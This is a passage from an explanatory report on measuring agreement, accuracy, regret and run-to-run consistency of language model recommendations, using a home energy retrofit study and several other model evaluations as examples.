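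The retrofit study's softest criterion, Top-5, is also much softer than accepting the best 5% of options. If the ranking covers the ten merged categories, Top-5 accepts half of them. Lau and Ho use softening to narrow a huge field to a few designs for closer study, but a homeowner may act on a single recommendation. Lau and Ho also warn that the top few per cent of designs do not necessarily perform within a few per cent of the best.

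### The same recommendations with a different kappa

Suppose Model X recommends option A for every home and Model Y recommends option B. Option A is best for 50% of homes and option B for 30%. Both options are among the five best for 80% of homes, only A is for 5%, only B is for another 5%, and neither is for the remaining 10%.

| | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0% | 80% |
| Only Model X right | 50% | 5% |
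| Only Model Y right | 30% | 5% |
| Both models wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Raw correctness agreement | 20% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Correctness kappa | −0.60 | 0.61 |
| Homes with the same recommendation | 0% | 0% |

Counting near-best answers as correct raises kappa from (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.60 to (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255 = 0.61, although neither model has changed any of its recommendations. An owner who asked both models would still get conflicting advice every time.

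Models X and Y can never both be right at Top-1, but they can at Top-5. This alone does not raise kappa. If ten options were ranked at random for every home, two models with different fixed choices would have a kappa of −0.11 at Top-1, Top-3 and Top-5. Kappa rises in the example because options A and B tend to suit the same homes. B is among the five best options for 94% of homes where A is, but for only a third of homes where A is not.

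### The carbon dioxide rise and the payback dip

If every model in the retrofit study answered for all 400 homes, the study's average accuracies and kappas are enough to calculate how often, on average, two of its six models were both right.

| Goal and scoring | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Correctness kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, Top-1 | 16% | 49% | 36% | −0.015 |
| CO2, Top-3 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 0.184 |
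| CO2, Top-5 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 0.280 |
| Payback, Top-1 | 3% | 16% | 81% | 0.203 |
| Payback, Top-3 | 12% | 32% | 56% | 0.195 |
| Payback, Top-5 | 19% | 32% | 49% | 0.285 |

On carbon dioxide, the models most likely resembled Models X and Y, recommending different packages that tended to rank near the top for the same homes. Many packages share features, which would produce this pattern. Packages 13, 14 and 15, for example, all replace gas appliances with electric ones, so all three should tend to rank higher where the electricity grid is clean and lower where it is not. This remains an inference without the individual recommendations.

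The rise does not mean that the models' advice became more alike. Each model gave one set of recommendations, which the researchers scored three times, so the models did not improve between Top-1 and Top-5. The rise is evidence about how the packages rank as well as about the models. *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* interprets it differently, as a sign that models agree more about which retrofit is right as their accuracy improves.

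Shu and Zhao explain the dip in agreement on payback by which homes the models get right. At Top-1, most models fail on the same homes, which raises agreement. At Top-3, they all get more homes right, but different ones, so agreement falls. At Top-5, more of them are right about the same homes, so agreement recovers.

The calculated shares partly support this account. From Top-1 to Top-3, the share of homes where exactly one model is right doubles from 16% to 32%, but the share expected by chance also doubles, from 20% to 40%, so kappa hardly changes. From Top-3 to Top-5, the expected share rises to 45% while the actual share stays at 32%, so kappa rises.

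The journal version compares the highest leave-one-out values, 0.296 at Top-1 and 0.227 at Top-3, which makes the dip look larger than the actual 0.008.

Gemini 2.0 probably accounts for much of the new disagreement at Top-3. At Top-1, it was right for 6.5% of homes and Grok 3 for at most 14.3%, so exactly one of the two was right for at most 20.8%. Under the looser Top-3 criterion, Gemini 2.0 was right for 44.0% and Grok 3 for 15.0%, so exactly one was right for at least 29%.

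### What guessing would score

The guessing baselines for the retrofit study depend on how the researchers carried the ranks of the sixteen packages over to the ten merged categories, but they do not explain this step.

They may have ranked the ten categories, for example by the best package in each, which gives the earlier baselines of 10%, 30% and 50%. Or they may have kept the ranking of sixteen packages and counted a recommendation as correct if it was in the same category as any of the top k. The top three packages could then all belong to one category, as packages 1, 2 and 3 do, and the top five could belong to only two.

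| Scoring | Guessing baseline, ten ranked categories | Guessing baseline, sixteen ranked packages | Average payback accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 10% | 10% | 11.0% |
| Top-3 | 30% | 10–30% | 28.0% |
| Top-5 | 50% | 20–50% | 34.8% |

If the researchers ranked the packages instead of the categories, the models' payback advice may have been better than guessing at Top-3 and Top-5. This matters for payback because packages 1, 2 and 3 differ in cost by at most $900 for a heat pump of a given size, so they may often rank close together. Grok 3's 19.5% at Top-5 is no better than guessing with either ranking method.

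A model that always recommends the same package can score below the guessing baseline. If that package rarely pays back quickly, the model will be wrong more often than a guesser who sometimes picks a better one.

Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. In the invented example, Model X is right for 50% of homes at Top-1 and 85% at Top-5 without using any facts about them. A fairer test would compare each model with the single answer that scores best across all 400 homes. The study does not report that score, so it is unclear how much of ChatGPT o3's 92.8% on carbon dioxide came from fitting the package to the home.

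### The most accurate model depends on the criterion

Gemini 2.0 had the lowest payback accuracy of the six models at Top-1 but the highest at Top-3 and Top-5. The increase from Top-1 to Top-3 is the share of its recommendations that ranked second or third by payback, and the increase from Top-3 to Top-5 is the share that ranked fourth or fifth.

| Position of the recommendation | Gemini 2.0 | Average of six models |
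|---|---|---|
| Best | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| Second or third | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| Fourth or fifth | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| Lower | 47.5% | 65.2% |

Gemini 2.0 found the best option for 26 homes and the second or third best for another 150. DeepSeek R1 had the highest Top-1 accuracy, finding the best option for 57 homes. Gemini 2.0 is therefore the better choice for an owner who would be happy with any of the three best options, but not for one who wants only the best, who would do better with DeepSeek R1.

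The most accurate model on carbon dioxide also changes, from Gemini 2.0 at Top-1 to ChatGPT o3 at Top-5. The least accurate changes from Grok 3 to DeepSeek R1.

The study claims that more accurate models agree less with the others. Gemini 2.0's low agreement on payback contradicts this claim at Top-1 but supports it at Top-5, although part of the low agreement at Top-5 may reflect the accuracy gap there.

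### Merging similar options

Merging options is another way to avoid penalising small differences. Unlike Top-k scoring, it also affects selection agreement.

Merging categories can never lower raw selection agreement, but it can lower kappa. In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) proves that almost any table with three or more categories contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. The exceptions are tables whose disagreements follow a special, uniform pattern. His example comes from Cohen's 1960 paper, in which the mothers and fathers of 200 children each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child.

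| Descriptions merged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.492 |
| 1 and 2 | 82% | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 80% | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 78% | 0.560 |

Merging descriptions 1 and 2 raises raw agreement the most, but it is the only merger that lowers kappa. Parents confused these two descriptions only 36% as often as chance predicts, so merging them discards a distinction the parents made fairly well. They confused descriptions 2 and 3 at 89% of the chance rate, so merging those two loses little.

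A researcher could therefore raise or lower kappa by choosing which categories to merge. In another of Warrens' examples, on the occupations of British fathers and sons, repeated mergers raise kappa from 0.182 to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282. He cautions against choosing categories on statistical grounds alone.

Shu and Zhao merged heat pumps that differ only in rated efficiency, but that difference matters for carbon dioxide emissions. Based on their heating ratings, the standard heat pump in package 11 uses about 41% more electricity than the heat pump in package 13 to deliver the same heat. After the merger, a language model that recommends package 11 gets full credit when package 13 is best.

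### Comparing shortlists

Researchers can also ask each model for several options and count how many options the lists share. Suppose one model lists packages 13, 15 and 12, and another lists 15, 13 and 14. Their first choices differ, so they have no selection agreement on this home, but two of their three packages match. An owner would learn that the models recommend similar work.

Overlap also needs a correction for chance. Two lists of three options drawn at random from the same ten share 0.9 options on average and have at least one in common 71% of the time. Overlap also ignores order unless researchers give more weight to the top places. The retrofit study cannot be used for this comparison, because it asked for one package per goal and only some models gave more than one.

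Researchers can also compare a shortlist with the reference ranking. *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* (2026) reports "top-3 hit rates", the share of homes for which the single best measure is among the model's three recommendations. The trained model scored 98.9% for carbon dioxide and 93.3% for payback.

Top-3 accuracy allows one recommendation and counts it as correct if it is among the three best options. If the true order from best to worst is 15, 13, 12, 10 and 14, a single recommendation of package 12 is correct. A shortlist that must contain the best option is scored differently, so a shortlist of packages 13, 12 and 10 is a miss because it omits package 15, although all three are good choices.

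The options also differ, because none of the 2025 study's sixteen packages contains solar panels or lighting. The 2026 payback calculation discounts future savings by 3% a year. Some of the 2026 study's measures are good choices for most homes. Solar panels make up 27% of the top-three entries for carbon dioxide, so if every home has three entries, they are among the best three for about 81% of homes. Water heaters make up 22% of entries, and heating or cooling upgrades 21%. A model that listed these three measures for every home might have a high hit rate, but the study does not test such a fixed list.

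One of its experiments suggests that detailed facts about the home had little effect on the scores. When the researchers hid up to 40% of the less basic facts, the trained model's hit rates changed little, to 98.5% and 93.2%. They interpret this as robustness to missing information, which would be useful to owners. But a model that gave largely the same shortlist for every home would be equally robust. The untrained model improved with fewer facts, from 79.3% to 82.4% on carbon dioxide and from 49.8% to 64.8% on payback. The researchers suggest that the shorter descriptions made the decision simpler.

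### Measuring what a wrong choice costs

None of these methods measures how much worse one option is than another. *Regret* measures this as the performance lost by taking the recommended option instead of the best one. In the invented figures below, two homes have the same ranking but very different regrets.

| Package | Home 1: CO2 saved per year | Regret | Home 2: CO2 saved per year | Regret |
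|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.0 tonnes | 0 | 5.0 tonnes | 0 |
| 13 | 4.9 tonnes | 0.1 | 3.5 tonnes | 1.5 |
| 12 | 4.8 tonnes | 0.2 | 3.4 tonnes | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 tonnes | 0.4 | 2.0 tonnes | 3.0 |

Top-3 scoring accepts package 12 for both homes, although choosing it would lose 4% of the possible saving in Home 1 and 32% in Home 2. A rule that accepted any package within 5% of the best saving would allow three packages for Home 1 and only one for Home 2. Researchers could calculate correctness kappa under this rule in the usual way.

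Engineers often express regret as a percentage of the best value and call it the *optimality gap*. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) uses a version of this gap to score language models that turn problems into mathematical optimisation models. A solver finds the best value for the language model's version of the problem, and the gap is how far that value is from the known optimum.

Accuracy and regret can rank models differently. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models in 324 scenarios where a model must decide how far to rely on partners whose work may be faulty. They could calculate the expected cost of every action, and divided each regret by the difference between the highest and lowest expected costs.

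| Model | Decision accuracy | Average normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 3.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 1.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 6.68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 5.19% |

DeepSeek made more wrong decisions than Gemini, but its mistakes had lower regret on average. The two models' confidence intervals overlap for accuracy but not for regret, so the difference in regret is better established.

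Two mistakes from the same test each count as one error when accuracy is measured, but one raised the expected cost much more than the other. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid for an unnecessary check, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, or about 2.5%. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 helped the wrong partner, which raised the expected cost from 12.385 to 14.313, or about 16%.

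Regret also has weaknesses. Chu and Huang divide it by the range between the best and worst options, so adding one terrible option to the list makes every other mistake look smaller. Dividing by the best value avoids this but gives huge percentages when even the best option saves very little. Calculating regret also requires accurate performance figures for the options, while Top-k scoring requires only their correct order.

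The retrofit researchers already have simulated carbon dioxide savings for every package, so they could calculate the regret of each recommendation. They could also measure how far apart two models' recommendations are in tonnes saved, which would separate trivial disagreements from serious ones. Regret in payback time would be harder to use, because a package that saves only a few dollars a year can take centuries to pay back, and a few homes with such packages could dominate the average. Lifetime savings minus cost would be a steadier measure, but it would require corrected energy bills.

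## Asking the same model again

The comparisons so far have treated each model as having one recommendation per house, but a model may give a different one when asked again. The retrofit researchers noticed such changes but did not measure them, so some of the disagreement they found between models may come from variation between runs of the same model.

### Why an identical prompt gives different answers

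Sampling is the most familiar reason a model answers the same question differently. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, because the system then always picks the most likely token, but the answers can still differ.

One remaining cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny differences that result can change which token ranks first, and therefore the rest of the answer.

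In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had models rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests again without changing a character. Agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, so waiting a day added almost no variation. Four commercial providers had median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. The researchers also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. This helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose 8.4-fold when it handled many requests at once. Their test was close to a worst case, because the candidates were almost tied and a single changed position altered the whole ranking. A homeowner choosing between two nearly equal packages would be in a similar situation.

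Providers can also change the model behind a name, and users may not be told. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites earlier research that found large changes in behaviour between two dated versions of one commercial model. *Ask Again* (2026) collected 1,200 sets of repeated answer lists from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with roughly fifty lists per set. Half of the sets took no more than about three minutes to collect on Gemini and Perplexity, and seven on ChatGPT. Even so, the model label changed within 97 Gemini sets and four ChatGPT sets, while Perplexity gave no label.

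Lists with different labels were not consistently less similar than lists with the same label, so most of the variation had some other cause. The study measured similarity with *rank-biased overlap*, a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) that gives more weight to the top of the list. ChatGPT's lists were slightly less similar when their labels differed (0.929 against 0.953), while Gemini's were slightly more similar (0.705 against 0.685).

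### Changed wording is a separate test

Measuring run-to-run consistency requires using the same prompt each time. If an owner asks once about "cutting emissions" and once about "going green", any change in the answer could come from the wording or from variation between runs, and two answers are not enough to tell which.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. For wording, the researchers gave each model five paraphrases of every task and divided its accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. Sensitivity to paraphrasing differed substantially between models. The ratio can miss changes, because a model that gets ten tasks right with one wording and ten different tasks right with another has a perfect score.

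Adding a sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer much more than paraphrasing the prompt does. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave models simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast later returns better than the historical average does. Some prompts included a sentence about earlier research, which was either sceptical or optimistic about forecasting. The table shows how often each model concluded that its forecast would beat the average, on the same 160 datasets.

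| Model | Sceptical sentence | No added sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A careful analyst might reasonably give the sentence some weight because it contains a claim about the evidence. But it also made the models more likely to report success on datasets that contained nothing to forecast. If an owner mentions having heard good things about heat pumps the first time they ask but not the second, they have asked two different questions, and the answers are not repeats.

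### Three measures of consistency

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which every run gives the same answer, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model recommends package 15 for a house in 80% of runs and package 13 in the other 20%, two runs match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), five runs all match 33% of the time, and ten runs all match 11% of the time. A study with ten runs will therefore report a lower share than a study with two, even for the same model. The share of pairs of runs that match, averaged across cases, avoids this problem.

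Researchers can also calculate kappa or Krippendorff's alpha by treating each run as a rater. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) calculated alpha for models that predicted how people would answer two survey questions. Over ten runs, alpha was between 0.97 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Both measures are undefined when a model gives every house the same answer on every run.

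The third measure, *outcome consistency*, is based only on whether each run succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs in which the model succeeds. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

The formula is closely related to kappa. Two independent runs get the same mark with probability p² + (1 − p)². If chance agreement is fixed at one half, as for coin tosses, agreement beyond chance is

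(p² + (1 − p)² − ½) / ½ = (2p − 1)²

| Success rate on a task | Two runs get the same mark | Outcome consistency | Average estimate from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that always fails scores 1 on outcome consistency, the same as a model that always succeeds. It scores 1 even if it names a different wrong package each time, because outcome consistency is correctness agreement measured between runs of one model, and neither measure distinguishes one wrong answer from another.

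Outcome consistency is still useful alongside accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy may succeed in every run on 60% of tasks and in none on the rest, which gives an outcome consistency of 1. Another with the same accuracy may succeed in 60% of runs on every task, which gives 0.04. An engineer could learn which tasks not to give the first model, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

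The last column of the table shows a bias in small samples. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a model with a 50% chance of success on each run averages 0.20 instead of 0. The average share of pairs of different runs that match doesn't have this bias. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a corrected score.

### How run noise hides agreement between models

Two models with the same tendencies can still appear to disagree. Suppose that, for a given house, both recommend package 15 in 80% of runs and package 13 in 20%. If a researcher runs each model once, the two recommendations will match only 68% of the time. A researcher who sees a mismatch might wrongly conclude that the models assess the house differently.

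Kappa can make the two models look even more different. In a version of the example with many houses, both models favour package 15 for half the houses and package 13 for the other half, always with an 80/20 split. Each package then receives half of all recommendations, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. If each model always gave its favoured answer, kappa would be 1.

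The remedy is to run each model more than once and compare two rates. One is how often a model matches itself, and the other is how often it matches the other model. If one model gives option i with probability qᵢ and the other with probability sᵢ, and all runs are independent, then

average self-match rate − match rate between models = ½ Σ(qᵢ − sᵢ)²

The difference is zero only if each option is equally common in both models' answers. In the example, both match rates are 68%, so all the disagreement is run noise. If the second model instead favoured package 13 by 80 to 20, each model would still match itself 68% of the time, but they would match each other only 32% of the time, a real difference of 36 points.

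In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, Motger, Franch and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for ten models and 100 app functions, such as streaming music. They asked each model ten times for twenty apps that perform each function, and again measured similarity with rank-biased overlap.

| Models | Runs of the same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
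| Four proprietary models | 0.804 | 0.565 |
| Six open models, run locally | 0.594 | 0.384 |
| All ten | 0.678 | 0.430 |

The models did recommend different apps, but comparing only the last column would have overstated the difference. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most similar pair, scored 0.602 with each other, but GPT-5.3 scored only 0.748 with itself and Claude scored 0.864 with itself.

Agreement depended as much on the subject as on the model. For streaming music, where a few apps dominate, average agreement was 0.905 between runs of the same model and 0.789 between different models. For changing fonts, the averages were 0.298 and 0.045. Motger and colleagues expected that telling the models which criterion to rank by would make their lists more similar, but it made different models agree less. The study had no reference ranking, so it could not determine which lists were better.

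### Repeated engineering designs

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated tests of language models on EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine engineering fields, including structures, control systems and robotics. Programs, many of them engineering simulations, check whether each design meets its requirements. Each model attempted its tasks three times. DeepSeek-v3, which cannot process images, attempted only the tasks without them. The researchers measured consistency by dividing the number of tasks a model passed all three times by the number it passed at least once.

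| Model | Average pass rate | Always passed / ever passed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29.2% | 0.62 |
| o3 | 34.4% | 0.61 |
| o4-mini-high | 34.0% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 17.9% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2% | 0.20 |

Even o1, which had the highest ratio, failed at least one run on 38% of the tasks it passed in another. Anyone who saw only one successful run would have overestimated its reliability.

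The ratio ignores tasks that a model never passes, so consistent failure doesn't raise it. This matters in EngDesign, where every model failed all its attempts at analog circuit design and so would have had an outcome consistency of 1 on those tasks.

The two measures can rank models quite differently. If the pass rates and ratios cover the same tasks, o3 always passed 24% to 28% of them and had mixed results on 15% to 18%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always passed only 4% to 6% and had mixed results on 15% to 24%. Outcome consistency would then be similar for the two models, at 0.84 to 0.86 for o3 and 0.78 to 0.86 for Gemini. The ratio is three times as high for o3 mainly because o3 passed many more tasks. Having mixed results on fewer tasks contributed much less.

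In one study of software design, a model gave consistent but wrong answers. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, asked three models for class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they relate. The diagrams were for two systems, a hospital billing program and a sensor network, and the researchers tried three wordings and three styles of prompt for each. They ran every combination ten times and compared the resulting 540 diagrams with experts' designs.

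Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave very similar diagrams each time for the same prompt, but it repeatedly left out relationships that the design required. With the plainest prompts for the billing system, it found none of the relationships in the experts' design. Adding examples of good and bad designs to the prompt raised the share it found to between 43% and 57%, depending on the wording. GPT-4o-mini was also consistent and kept making the same kinds of mistake, while the number of parts and relationships in Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagrams varied from run to run. None of the three models ever used the pattern that the experts considered necessary for the sensor network.

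The study's stability index adds variation between runs to variation between wordings, which partly obscures these findings. With the plainest prompts, Claude had the lowest index of the three models (0.77, compared with about 0.91 for Gemini), even though its diagrams changed mainly when the wording did. An engineer who always used the same prompt would have found Claude steadier than Gemini.

### Whether accuracy brings consistency

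High accuracy guarantees some consistency. A model with average accuracy a has the lowest outcome consistency, (2a − 1)², when its success rate is the same on every task. This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%, but only 0.04 at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a separate test of reliability is unnecessary only when accuracy is nearly perfect, a level current models have not reached on realistic tasks.

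The researchers tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, which take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Each model attempted the 165 general research tasks in one test, GAIA, and 26 customer service tasks from another, τ-bench. It attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it.

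Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The reliability score also covers how models handle paraphrasing and technical faults, and how well their stated confidence matches their success, so its slow growth does not only reflect differences between repeated runs. But outcome consistency was low for all fifteen models, and the researchers list consistency among the qualities that improved least. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. The tests used a temperature of zero, which removes sampling, so ordinary use may produce more variation than the researchers found.

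Simple classification gives much steadier answers. *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models on labelling 1,350 news articles about companies as positive or negative for the next day's share price. Each model labelled every article five times at a temperature of zero. According to the abstract, models gave the same label all five times for 90% to 98% of articles. The detailed results range more widely, from 98.4% for the largest Gemma model down to 86.0% and 76.2% for two small DeepSeek models.

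The labels matched a news service's own positive and negative tags for 76% to 88% of articles, but they predicted share price movements no better than chance. Megahed and colleagues attribute the poor price predictions to the task, since a news article may contain little information about the next day's price. A user who saw the same label five times would have had no sign that it did not predict the price.

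A steady accuracy score is even weaker evidence, because an average over many questions is stable even when the individual answers are not. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on project management questions, accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about each of 400 homes on every run. Its accuracy would stay within about five points of 40% in 95% of runs, yet about 48% of its answers would change from right to wrong or wrong to right between any two runs.

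### Models from late 2026

Newer models still vary when asked the same question again. In Liu's forecasting experiment, each model analysed forty of the datasets three times with identical instructions. Half of the forty datasets contained a real signal and the rest contained none.

| Model | Two runs reach different conclusions | Share of variance due to the run | All three runs agree, no signal | All three runs agree, signal present |
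|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 26% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 41% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% | 46% | 70% | 70% |

The third column gives the variation between runs on the same dataset as a share of all the variation in a model's conclusions. For yes-or-no answers, subtracting this share from 1 gives approximately the kappa between two runs, which is 0.74 for Claude, 0.59 for Sol and 0.54 for Terra. Almost half of the variation in Terra's conclusions was therefore unrelated to the data. Small differences between the models in the last two columns are unreliable because each column is based on only twenty datasets.

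As in engineering advice, the models had to analyse data and commit to a conclusion. But they could also write programs and test many forecasts, so their runs had more chances to diverge than if they had chosen from a list. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B was far less consistent. Its three runs agreed on 45% of the datasets without a signal and 15% of those with one, whereas three coin tosses would agree 25% of the time.

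OpenAI offered Sol and Terra only under names without dates, so it could also have updated the models without Liu knowing. To avoid mistaking such a change for an effect of new instructions in a later experiment, Liu ran the original instructions again alongside the new ones. In the repeat runs on datasets without a signal, Sol wrongly reported success in 20% of cases, up from 16%, and Terra in 41%, down from 44%. These small changes gave no sign of a major update.

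### How many times to ask

A researcher with hundreds of test houses can estimate a model's average consistency from two runs per house. With 400 houses and a match rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Identifying which houses produce unstable answers takes more runs. Megahed and colleagues chose five runs, within the range of three to ten typical of studies with human raters. They preferred an odd number because it makes ties less likely. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with thirty runs of each prompt.

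An owner has only one house, so they can learn about consistency only from repeated runs on it. The next table assumes that the model chooses between two packages and that the runs are independent.

| Number of runs | 80/20 split: runs show some disagreement | 80/20 split: majority names the favoured package | 60/40 split: runs show some disagreement | 60/40 split: majority names the favoured package |
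|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 90% | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 67% | 94% | 91% | 68% |
| 9 | 87% | 98% | 99% | 73% |
| 15 | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 79% |

Five runs are a sensible start. They usually show when a model's answers are split almost evenly, and they reliably identify the package it favours when it has a clear preference. Five identical answers do not prove that the model always gives that answer, since a model that gives it only 55% of the time will still give it five times in a row about one time in twenty. Ten identical answers rule out any rate below about 74%, with about 95% confidence.

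Each run should use exactly the same text in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. If the provider shows the model's name or version, the owner should record it for each run.

If five runs split three to two, further runs are a slow way to find out which package the model recommends more often. If it recommends one package 60% of the time and the other 40%, the second would still get a majority of fifteen runs about one time in five. The owner would learn more by comparing the two packages' costs and savings.

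## When accurate models make the same mistakes

On the retrofit study's carbon dioxide goal, the two most accurate models agreed least with the others about which homes they got right. Much larger studies of multiple-choice tests found the opposite pattern. When two accurate models both get a question wrong, they are more likely than two weak models to choose the same wrong answer.

### How often models share a wrong answer

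*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The study compared every pair of models within each of two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

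| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong option if both guessed | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs above the guessing rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

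The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a model pair adds to the rate of matching wrong answers, holding the other characteristics constant. Effects are in percentage points, and accuracy is in standard deviations from the average model.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate (average accuracy, different companies) | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
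| Same base architecture | Not included | +7.6 |
| One standard deviation more accurate, first model | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| One standard deviation more accurate, second model | +5.4 | +1.3 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Share of variation explained | 61% | 34% |

The Hugging Face regression also controls for other characteristics, including the models' sizes. HELM covers many proprietary models whose makers do not publish such details. The product term is positive when both models are above average or both below, and negative when one is above and the other below. Adding up the terms gives these rates for models from different companies:

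| Accuracy of the two models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 73.7% | 44.8% |
| One above, one below | 57.6% | 37.5% |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 51.9% | 39.4% |

The effect of accuracy is large on HELM and modest on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third test, in which twenty models scored how well the CV matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

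More accurate models can share fewer errors in total even if they choose the same wrong option more often when both are wrong. Suppose two models with 50% accuracy choose the same wrong option on half of the questions that both get wrong, and two models with 80% accuracy do so on three-quarters. If each model's failures are unrelated to the other's, the weaker models are both wrong on 25% of questions and share an error on 12.5%. The stronger models are both wrong on 4% and share an error on 3%.

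The questions may also explain part of the trend. As models improve, they stop failing easy questions, and the questions they still get wrong may have an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and better models may be more likely to choose them.

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, but six of those questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. But these were exceptions among more than 12,000 questions, and every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than guessing would produce.

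### CAPA, a measure that separates different wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out every question that at least one model got right. Correctness agreement includes those questions but treats all wrong answers alike. Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to avoid both limitations. It has the same form as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

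In its simplest version, observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models choose the same option. Two different wrong answers therefore count as a disagreement.

Chance agreement corrects for accuracy. It assumes that the models succeed on unrelated questions and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For accuracies a and b and a list of m options, this gives

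chance = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

Two models that each choose the best of ten retrofit categories for 40% of homes would agree by chance on 0.16 + 0.36 / 9 = 0.20 of all homes. The table compares four invented pairs of models, all with 40% accuracy.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong, same category | Both wrong, different categories | Correctness kappa | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers scattered | 16% | 4% | 32% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
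| Same wrong answer whenever both fail | 16% | 36% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Never the same wrong answer | 16% | 0% | 36% | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Same recommendation for every home | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

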